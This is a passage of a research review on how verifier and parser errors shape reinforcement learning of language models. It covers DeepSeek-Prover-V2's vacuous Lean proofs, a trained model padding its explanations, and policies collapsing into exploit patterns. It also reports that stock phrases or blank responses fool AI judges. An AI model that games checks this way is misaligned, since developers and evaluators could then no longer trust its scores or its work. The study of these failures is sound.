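DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, appears to have relied on this method for its proof-writing models. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the models in Lean 4.9.0, using the same environment as for the previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. A researcher who worked on both versions said in an online discussion that the earlier checker relied on warning messages and that the new one should work the same way.

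That discussion took place in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread about the new models that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's forum on 30 April 2025. Within a day, another member pointed out that two proofs in DeepSeek's report did not seem to prove anything significant. Others then traced the problem to a fault in Lean's front end.

The fault involved a command that searches Lean's library for a way to complete the current step. When the search fails, the command lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder. In Lean 4.9.0, if the proof also contained a certain mismatch between types, the front end stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel and printed neither an error nor the usual warning.

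A checker that looked for errors and warnings gave a vacuous pass. The kernel had never received the theorem, so it had not approved a false one. Lean had not added the theorem to its record either, so any later proof that tried to use it would have failed.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out that asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms (the assumptions it rests on) would have caught the problem, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Building the whole file in the normal way would not have caught it. A separate tool that sends finished theorems through the kernel again, which Rute calls the gold standard, would not have caught it on its own either, because there was no finished theorem to check.

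Accounts differ on when the fault ended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that version 4.20.0 fixed it. But members of Jiang's thread found that the warning was missing only in versions up to 4.12.0, and traced a separate fault, in the command that lists axioms, to version 4.19.0. Both may be right if the symptom disappeared before version 4.20.0 removed the underlying cause. The community has since released comparator, a stricter tool for evaluating proofs.

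### DeepSeek's "skill discovery"

The fault affected at least three DeepSeek proofs, one for a problem in miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The miniF2F problem was in the half of the benchmark that DeepSeek used for training, so the company's headline score of 88.9% on the test half did not depend on it.

Ren and colleagues interpreted the PutnamBench proofs very differently. Their larger model, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had solved 49 of the 658 problems. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 of the rest, for a total of 62. The smaller model often used certain results about the sizes of sets that the larger one did not use. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they suggested that this technique had helped it solve the extra problems. They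 printed two proofs as examples, both among the three that the fault affected. Their report does not mention a fault in Lean.

The scores already looked odd. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned in words first. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, reasoning first raised its score from 24.7% to 29.6%, as expected. The unexplained reversal on PutnamBench was a good reason to read the proofs.

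Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify the three proofs as failures of the evaluation. That is clearly the better account of them, but three examples do not show how many of the other PutnamBench solutions were false.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, provide better evidence on how common such proofs are. They ran the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems, sampling complete proofs independently or using a guided search that first proposed intermediate steps. They initially accepted any proof that compiled, meaning that Lean processed it without errors, and did not contain the placeholder word "sorry". They then asked Lean for the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed those that depended on the placeholder.

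| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were unfinished. Going from 32 to 128 attempts made the independent method look better than it was, because it added five apparent solutions but only one real one. At 128 attempts, the false share was about the same for the independent method and the guided search. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the guided search for the false proofs, although it used compilation as part of its reward and so could have steered towards them.

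These figures do not correct DeepSeek's total of 62, because Vamshi and Yang used a later version of Lean, 4.15.0, and members of Jiang's thread had found that later versions did print the warning. The initial check in the new study missed the same gap in the proof for a different reason. It searched the proof's text for the word "sorry", but Lean's search command can insert that placeholder without the word appearing there.

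DeepSeek's report describes the pattern as a skill. Forum members explained the fault, though Vamshi and Yang credit the report with identifying it.

### Did training reinforce the false proofs?

DeepSeek's training gave false accepts two ways to spread. In a stage called expert iteration, a model attempted problems that earlier versions had not solved, and every proof that passed the checker became training data for the next version. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it did not. An unfinished proof that passed therefore counted as much as a real one in both stages.

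The false miniF2F proof probably became training data. Ren and colleagues collected their solutions to the half of miniF2F containing this problem during training, except for two that the large model found later, both for problems from a different part of the benchmark. If the false proof came from expert iteration, their procedure would have added it to the next model's training examples.

Other evidence suggests that the small model learned the pattern. The fault produced a false accept only when a proof contained both the search command and the type mismatch. In Jiang's thread, a member who had at first called the combination a coincidence changed his mind after finding that the results about set sizes supplied the mismatch. The problems gave the model no obvious reason to use those results. The researcher who had worked on both DeepSeek versions said he had not seen the search command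 in any proof from the earlier version.

The same audit by Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, on any of four benchmarks. Kimina's developers had a proof server that counted such proofs as incomplete. If they used it in training, training would not have rewarded the model for writing them.

Only one of DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F solutions used the search command, which is some evidence against a strong learned habit. Rute found this surprising, since a model that had discovered a way to pass almost any problem might be expected to use it everywhere. Another forum member replied that training had perhaps been too short. It is also unclear why the large model did not learn the habit, since it too learned from proofs collected by expert iteration. The small model may have acquired it mainly in its own reinforcement learning, but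 DeepSeek's report has no figures that would test this.

Reinforcement by training is a more likely explanation than coincidence, at least for the small model on PutnamBench. The evidence does not support the broader claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". They offer the DeepSeek proofs as an illustration and did not run a training experiment.

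DeepSeek could use its own records to count how often the pattern appeared at successive stages of training. A rise after the first false accepts would support the training explanation. For a stronger test, DeepSeek could train two copies of the same model, one with the faulty checker and one with a repaired checker. If both copies used the pattern equally often, the false rewards could not be the cause.

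## What do models learn when an extraction error is rewarded?

When a verifier occasionally accepts a wrong answer, training can teach the model to produce such answers regularly. It can also teach the model to avoid forms of answer that a parser wrongly rejects. Which habits develop depends on how training compares outputs and how often the model produces outputs the verifier misjudges.

### How group-relative training treats a false accept

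Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy's outputs for one prompt differ because it chooses words partly at random. Once the verifier has given each of them a reward of 1 or 0, the training program calculates the group's mean reward, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how spread out the rewards are. An output with reward r gets an advantage of

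A = (r − μ) / σ.

Finally, the program adjusts the policy so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage leads to a stronger adjustment.

Suppose all eight outputs in a group are wrong, but the verifier accepts one because the parser misses its error. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted output gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. The formula uses only the rewards, so a correct answer would also get 2.65 if it were the only one accepted.

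The effect of a false accept depends on how the rest of the group scored. If the verifier accepts k of G outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one has −√(k/(G − k)). If four of the other seven answers had been correct, the false accept's advantage would have been only 0.77. False accepts therefore have the most influence on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. If the verifier accepts all eight outputs, every advantage is zero, so a policy that triggers the error every time learns nothing more from that prompt.

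The same parser gap can push the policy in opposite directions, depending on what the verifier checks for. Training steers the policy away from forms of writing that the parser cannot read if the verifier checks for a matching answer, and towards those forms if it checks for violations.

### What error rates can predict

Gupta and Joshi set out a simple model of how verifier errors affect training. Let ρ⁺ be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ the false-reject rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A correct output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Because training subtracts the group's mean, only the difference between these two matters:

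J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 30%, correct outputs receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.6. The policy should still learn the task, but from a signal 60% as strong. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength by a further factor.) At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong outputs receive more reward on average than correct ones.

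Experiments with random errors partly support the model. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, on code generation, false accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same J.

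In the model, the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. Errors caused by a parser also depend on how the output is written, which the policy can change. Suppose the parser misses one kind of sentence, 1% of wrong outputs rely on it, and the verifier makes no other mistakes. J is then 0.99, and an auditor would expect training to go almost perfectly. If training leads the policy to use that kind of sentence in every wrong output, J falls to 0. The false-accept rate therefore depends partly on training, so a measurement taken before training cannot capture it. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

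### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 problems, with four answers per problem. The researchers built errors into the verifier that supplied the reward and measured true accuracy with a correct verifier.

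The table gives the percentage of attempts at new problems that each model got right after training.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
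| Rejects correct answers that lack that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false rejects delay learning, so the policy improves more slowly but ends up at a similar level. This fits Qwen better than OLMo, which finished 13.5 points below its normal result when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but the experiment does not show this.

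A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer, right or wrong, by about step 50. The advantages within most groups were then zero, so accuracy stopped improving well short of its normal level.

The programming word caused the policy to collapse into writing something that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result, rather than adding the word to an ordinary calculation. At the start of training, a normal attempt was right about one time in five, so it earned an average reward of about 0.2, while an answer with the word always earned 1.

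The error-rate model cannot explain why Qwen lost nearly all the ability it had started with. The faulty verifier still accepted correct answers, so its false-reject rate was zero and J could not fall below zero. At worst, the error-rate model therefore predicts that the policy will learn nothing.

To find out why one word did so much more damage than another, the researchers defined a phrase's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that the correct verifier would give to outputs containing the phrase. It is positive if those outputs tend to be right more often than others. They then ran 51 more training runs, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs show the pattern:

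| Share of outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase that accompanied bad answers caused a collapse, but a rarer one faded and did little harm. Phrases that accompanied good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the policy learned them along with the correct method.

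Reducing the number of verifier errors could even make training worse. When Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss rule to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. But final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the new rule steadily pushed the policy towards that side.

The effect also depended on how reliable the error was. When the programming word worked only 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not learn to exploit the word and finished close to normal. This offers little reassurance about parsers, because most are ordinary programs that misread the same text the same way every time.

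Using the correct verifier for one training step in ten was enough to make most runs that would have plateaued learn late instead, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

In these experiments, the researchers extracted every answer normally and then changed the verdict. The results therefore show how a systematic error affects training, whatever its source, but not which errors a real parser would produce.

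### Learning around false rejects

A policy can often avoid a verifier's systematic false rejections by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned a repetition pattern that caused the language detector to err. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

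The same thing happens with ordinary answer checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned to box their answers to satisfy Math-Verify, the library that Xin measured for sensitivity to format. This is mostly harmless, since a boxed answer is as good as an unboxed one and easier to grade.

False rejects can still make training less effective. In one study that the survey covers, a policy trained with a rule-based checker's natural false rejects scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers repaired them. In another, a policy trained with artificial false rejects tied to format scored 20.4, and a correction to the training method raised this to 31.2. A policy also cannot learn from a checker that rejects every answer in a subject, because no answer earns more reward than the others.

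### Random extraction errors and optimistic scores

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, came closer to testing extraction itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access policies, which are programs that allow or block a request based on ten facts, such as the user's role. An extraction program listed the facts each explanation cited. The researchers could compute the policy's decision for all 124,416 combinations of facts, so they knew exactly which facts had determined each decision. The true score rewarded explanations that cited those facts and no others.

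They then made seven kinds of faulty verifier. One simulated extraction errors by randomly switching each fact between "cited" and "not cited". The sufficiency verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The recall-only verifier checked whether the explanation included the right facts but ignored any extra ones. Of the other four, one checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, one merged similar facts, one used an outdated policy, and one replaced the extraction program with a judge model.

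Before the main training runs, the researchers audited the verifiers without using the policy model. They wrote texts that cited known sets of facts, including faithful explanations, partial ones and ones padded with every fact. They measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, meaning it scored texts too high on average, or pessimistic, meaning it scored them too low.

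After the main runs, the researchers repeated this audit on the policies used for training. The selection errors below come from that repeat. Each run had 150 steps with groups of eight outputs and began with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
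| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Merged facts | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

With 15% or 30% extraction noise, the model ended up worse than it had started, so Arunkumar and colleagues understate the effect at these rates when they say that noise dilutes learning. One reason is that each explanation involves ten facts, so at a 15% error rate the chance that the verifier misreads at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Noise also did more damage when the training method was less stable. In an earlier run with no limit on the size of each adjustment, 15% noise reduced the true score to 0.083, although that score comes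 from only eight test cases.

The model exploited the sufficiency verifier, though it could not exploit random noise. Citing more facts can never make an explanation less sufficient, so the model padded its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited facts rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's final score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The recall-only verifier encouraged the same padding.

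The paper reports that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error, after adjusting for training steps on which all eight outputs got the same reward and the model learned nothing. Without that adjustment, the difference mostly disappears, since the sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage.

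The verifiers differed more clearly in how visible the damage was. The verifier with 15% noise ended up scoring explanations about 0.15 too low, so a developer watching the reward would have seen that something was wrong, whereas with the sufficiency verifier they would have seen a nearly perfect score.

The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. In all ten further runs, which used different software and settings, the sufficiency verifier reduced the true score relative to a correct verifier, and in seven the reduction was more than twice its standard error. But the reductions across all ten ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs.

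The model exploited verifiers that had no extraction fault. Their parser found every cited fact, but the check did not penalise unnecessary ones. The extraction noise was random, adding citations as well as removing them, so the model had no pattern to learn. Arunkumar and colleagues did not test a parser that consistently misses violations written in a certain way. Its errors would be predictable and would let violations pass.

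### Experiments with real extraction steps

A few experiments involve parsers that developers might actually use. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more accurate. One of them, KnowRL, sums rewards for using the required format, answering correctly and stating facts that a reference source supports.

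On open-ended prompts, two of KnowRL's three rewards gave no useful signal. The model never produced the tags that the format reward required. The factuality reward depended on looking up Wikipedia pages by title, and questions do not have titles. A reward that is the same for every output has no effect in group-relative training, because subtracting the mean removes it. A developer could therefore believe that a model was learning to be factual when the factuality reward had no influence on it.

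The researchers found a separate extraction fault in KnowRL's original setup, which uses short questions. The code left out the opening tag of the model's reasoning before passing the text to the fact extractor. This cut the average number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response, and two-fifths of responses yielded none. With the same training settings, the model came to refuse almost every question whether or not the researchers had repaired the fault. In the final fifth of training, its refusal rate was 96.8% with the fault and 98.3% without it.

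The reward for correct answers explains this better than the parser does. It gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is less than 1 unless p is above two-thirds. Refusing was thus the better choice on most hard questions. The extraction fault was real and large, but it did not cause the collapse.

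In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) told two models with 3 billion parameters to answer medical questions with their reasoning inside one pair of tags and their answer inside another. Some responses put the reasoning before the tags instead. Tarek and Beheshti also penalised responses that gave the answer away without reasoning, but the check for this covered only the text inside the reasoning tags, so it could not examine reasoning placed elsewhere. They therefore added a second penalty for writing too many words before the opening tag. In one comparison, 13% of responses broke the format without the penalties and 2% did with them.

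Tarek and Beheshti describe the misplaced reasoning as reward hacking, but their results do not clearly show that reward caused it. Qwen broke the rules in 60% of responses before training and in 23% after training without the penalties, so much of the problem may have been difficulty following instructions. Llama's results fit their explanation better, since its rate rose from 3% to 11% after training without the penalties and to 6% after training with them. But the penalties did not help Llama on a different set of health questions.

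A small open testbed compared three ways of extracting answers to school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the output was the most accurate, ahead of accepting a match anywhere in the text or reading only the text inside answer tags. But it was the worst training reward. A model with half a billion parameters got 32% of test questions right after training with it, compared with 46% before training and 46% and 48% after training with the other two. The test had only 50 questions and each method had one training run, so this ranking could easily be due to chance.

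The testbed gave firmer evidence about format. When the tag-reading extractor supplied the reward, measured accuracy rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of outputs with the right tags rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy among tagged outputs rose only from about 24% to 30%, so most of the apparent progress came from putting answers in tags the parser could read.

Very few studies isolate extraction errors from other verifier errors. The only experiments in this section that changed what the parser found but left the rest of the verifier alone were the repair of KnowRL's missing tag, the comparison of three extractors, and the access-policy runs with random noise or a judge model as the extractor. None of these used a verifier that approves an output when its parser finds nothing wrong. The false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are a natural example of such approval, but there was no comparison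 run. We therefore still have no measurement of how quickly a policy would learn to hide violations from a parser.

### When models do not learn the exploit

Some attempts to produce this kind of behaviour have failed. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable verifier, and a secure verifier for comparison. The problem descriptions hinted at how to exploit each flaw. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using several variations of the training method. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

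EleutherAI measured exploitation as the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers. In the training run it describes, the gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that growth overstated exploitation, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed inadequate tests.

Gupta and Joshi report similar results elsewhere. In one study, weak programming tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and the amount of wrong code the tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps. In another, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests without first being trained on examples of it.

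These results probably differ from the collapses above because of how often the policy produced the rewarded behaviour by chance. Egashira and colleagues chose three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. EleutherAI's exploits ranged from trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, to relatively hard for the best open-source coding models of the time. Even a trivial exploit may almost never turn up by chance if ordinary programs have no reason to contain it. Egashira and colleagues also saw the effect of rarity in a different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, which never wrote the harmful programming word and learned arithmetic normally with the faulty verifier.

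The longer a model trains, the more likely it is to produce a rare output that exploits a parser gap. The arithmetic runs produced 128,000 outputs each (500 steps of 256). A sentence form that appears once in a thousand outputs would have turned up about 128 times, and more often if the early examples earned high advantages. A parser gap that ordinary writing can trigger is therefore riskier than a flaw that takes a complicated program to exploit.

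What is learned also depends on the model. EleutherAI trained several models on worked examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for flaws, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. This limits the wider evidence, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

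### Selection by reward and intent

Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a policy can learn to trigger a verifier error through selection alone, without any aim or any representation of the verifier. Intending to deceive would require more, such as predicting how the parser will read the output and writing accordingly.

The collapse in the arithmetic experiment looks like the result of selection. A model that had worked out the verifier's rule could have added the rewarded word to a correct calculation, but the policy adopted a whole style of writing associated with the word and lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Trial and error could also have produced the false proofs from DeepSeek's small model and OLMo's trick for confusing the language detector, although that trick looks cleverer.

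Some of EleutherAI's results involve something more general than selecting a particular pattern. Telling a model to find flaws led it to search for them. GPT-OSS went further and exploited types of flaw that its training examples had not included, even when nobody asked it to. It had apparently learned a broad tendency to look for exploits, though from worked examples rather than from reward.

One way to distinguish the two is to tell a model truthfully that a different parser will read its next output. A model that writes with the parser in mind should change its behaviour at once, whereas a habit produced by selection should continue until training removes it. Selection alone is enough to cause trouble for a developer. Keeping the parser's code secret does not prevent this, because the policy can find a gap by chance and the rewards will then reinforce the behaviour.

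## Does replacing the parser with an AI judge solve the problem?

An AI judge solves part of the problem and adds new ones. It can recognise correct answers in forms that no fixed rule covers, so a good judge causes fewer false rejects. But some judges approve outputs that contain no answer at all, and a policy trained against such a judge can end up producing mostly those outputs. The program that parses the judge's verdict can also make mistakes.

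### What judges can read that rules miss

How often a pattern search fails depends heavily on which model wrote the answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this on several multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the search failed on 1.3% of answers from the largest Gemma 3 model, 47.4% from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and 69.9% from the smallest EuroLLM model. A ranking based on that search would partly measure how the models format their answers.

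Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rules and judges on the same mathematical answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. (This is the Yuzhen Huang whom Xin cites, not the Huang of *MedScore*.) They had GPT-4o label answers to questions from four training datasets as right or wrong by comparing each answer with the reference. GPT-4o's labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

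The table shows their results on Skywork-OR1, the collection on which every verifier did worst. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | General-purpose judge | 94.8% | 72.1% |
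| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose judge | 97.9% | 88.0% |
| xVerify-3B | Judge trained to verify answers | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| General-Verifier | Judge trained to verify answers | 98.0% | 95.8% |

The clear gains came from judges trained to check answers. General-Verifier wrongly rejected about 4% of correct answers, compared with 12% for the rules, at almost the same precision. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than the rules, and the small DeepSeek model did much worse. Rules reject more correct answers outside mathematics. On general science questions, three rule-based verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

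A judge can also accept more wrong answers and reject more correct ones than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of another mathematics benchmark in which a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

### One verdict for two steps

A judge usually receives the question, the model's output and a reference answer, and replies yes or no. It has to find the answer in the output and compare it with the reference. A developer can print what a parser extracted, but a bare "yes" from a judge does not show which answer the judge compared, or whether it found one.

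Strictly, an extraction failure means that the wrong content, or none, reached the comparison. A mistake in the comparison itself is an error of judgement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a 2026 study, describes a clear case of the second kind. It tested whether judges could spot agents that appeared to have completed a task but had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the full task specification it scored 0.632, so missing information was not the problem.

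Developers can recover some of the lost record by having the judge write down the answer it found. The judge in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* did this in a separate field, and at least 99.99% of its 486,620 replies had the required form. In one example, a model mentioned the correct category of software weakness, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded "none" and gave no credit. Developers can check such a record against the model's output, but the record does not prove that the judge based its verdict on the answer it wrote down.

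### Parsing the judge's verdict

An AI judge's reply must also be parsed, and this second extraction step can reverse a correct judgement. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Its verdict parser first searched the judge's reply for "CORRECT". The word "INCORRECT" contains those letters, so the parser misread every rejection as an approval, which is an extraction failure in the strict sense. The researchers noticed because the totals were impossible given the transcripts they had read.

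More often, the parser finds no verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because the replies had hit a length limit, compared with almost none of the other judge's. When the researchers forced replies into a fixed machine-readable structure, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examined seven judges that gave scores from 1 to 10. For each judge, more than half of the unreadable replies either expressed the score in words or stopped before reaching it.

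As with any parser, the effect of a missing verdict depends on the default. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) failed closed, giving a score of zero when it could not recover a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) recorded malformed replies separately and never assigned them the nearest label. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tried five specific patterns and, if they all failed, used the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. This recovers more verdicts, but the last such word may not be the verdict.

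An AI judge can hide a parsing failure by supplying a verdict when an analysis has no clear verdict line. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) used three judge models to read other models' analyses of whether a piece of code was vulnerable. When an analysis ended with a clear verdict line, the judges nearly always agreed with it. About 5,200 analyses had no such line, yet the judges gave a verdict for all but 0.2% to 0.3% of them. Some of these analyses may have implied a verdict, but the resulting scores depended on which judge read them. A developer who saw only the verdicts would not know that the line was missing, whereas an ordinary parser would have reported that it found nothing.

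### Approving answers with no content

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that AI judges can give high scores to a response that ignores the prompt. It tested a "null model" that gave the same fixed response to every prompt. Judges gave it an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' answers, and a score of 9.55 on another benchmark, MT-Bench. The researchers had designed the response to cheat, so the result doesn't show what ordinary models would do.

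A reference answer should make this kind of mistake much harder to make, since the judge only has to check for a match. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with ten responses, each of which was blank, a symbol or a stock phrase. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false accept. The table gives the average false-accept rate across the ten responses and five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

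| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current judges. A more lasting finding is that accuracy on ordinary answers did not guarantee a low false-accept rate on these responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its average false-accept rate was more than four times as high.

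Faulty verdict parsing is unlikely to explain the errors, because Zhao and colleagues could read between 99.8% and 100% of each judge's verdicts on ordinary answers. Omni-Judge made these errors even though its standard format requires it to copy out the student's final answer before giving a verdict.

The prompt seems to matter a lot. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B on contentless and misleading answers, and it accepted at most 1.3% of each of the six main types. Their prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model's average false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

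Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution. If so, these are extraction failures in the strict sense, because the judge compared the reference with an answer that did not come from the output. The rate fell after they removed the question, which supports this idea but does not prove it. The rate remained high on general reasoning, which needs some other explanation.

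*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search to find many more such responses and tested them on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge wrongly accepted at least one response in the pool for more than 90% of questions. That is an upper bound, since a pool could hold hundreds of responses and each one replaced the whole answer. When the researchers instead added a response to the end of a genuine wrong solution, the average rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5% for a small Llama judge and 58.1% for Omni-Judge.

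### When a policy trains against a judge

Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that supplied the reward. The trained model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its outputs were the same formulaic phrase, and the judge marked about 90% of all its outputs correct.

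Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure develop while training a policy on mathematics problems with a group-relative method. A small judge re-examined answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's recall on rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently scored the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions.

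The reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 iterations. The reward then surged, while GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply. The policy had begun answering with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. A separate step had already extracted these answers and passed them to the judge, so the false accepts were errors of judgement. On general science questions, the reward and GPT-4o's score diverged after about 200 steps. The best accuracy in that run was 35.9%, compared with 41.4% when rules alone supplied the reward and 36.4% before training.

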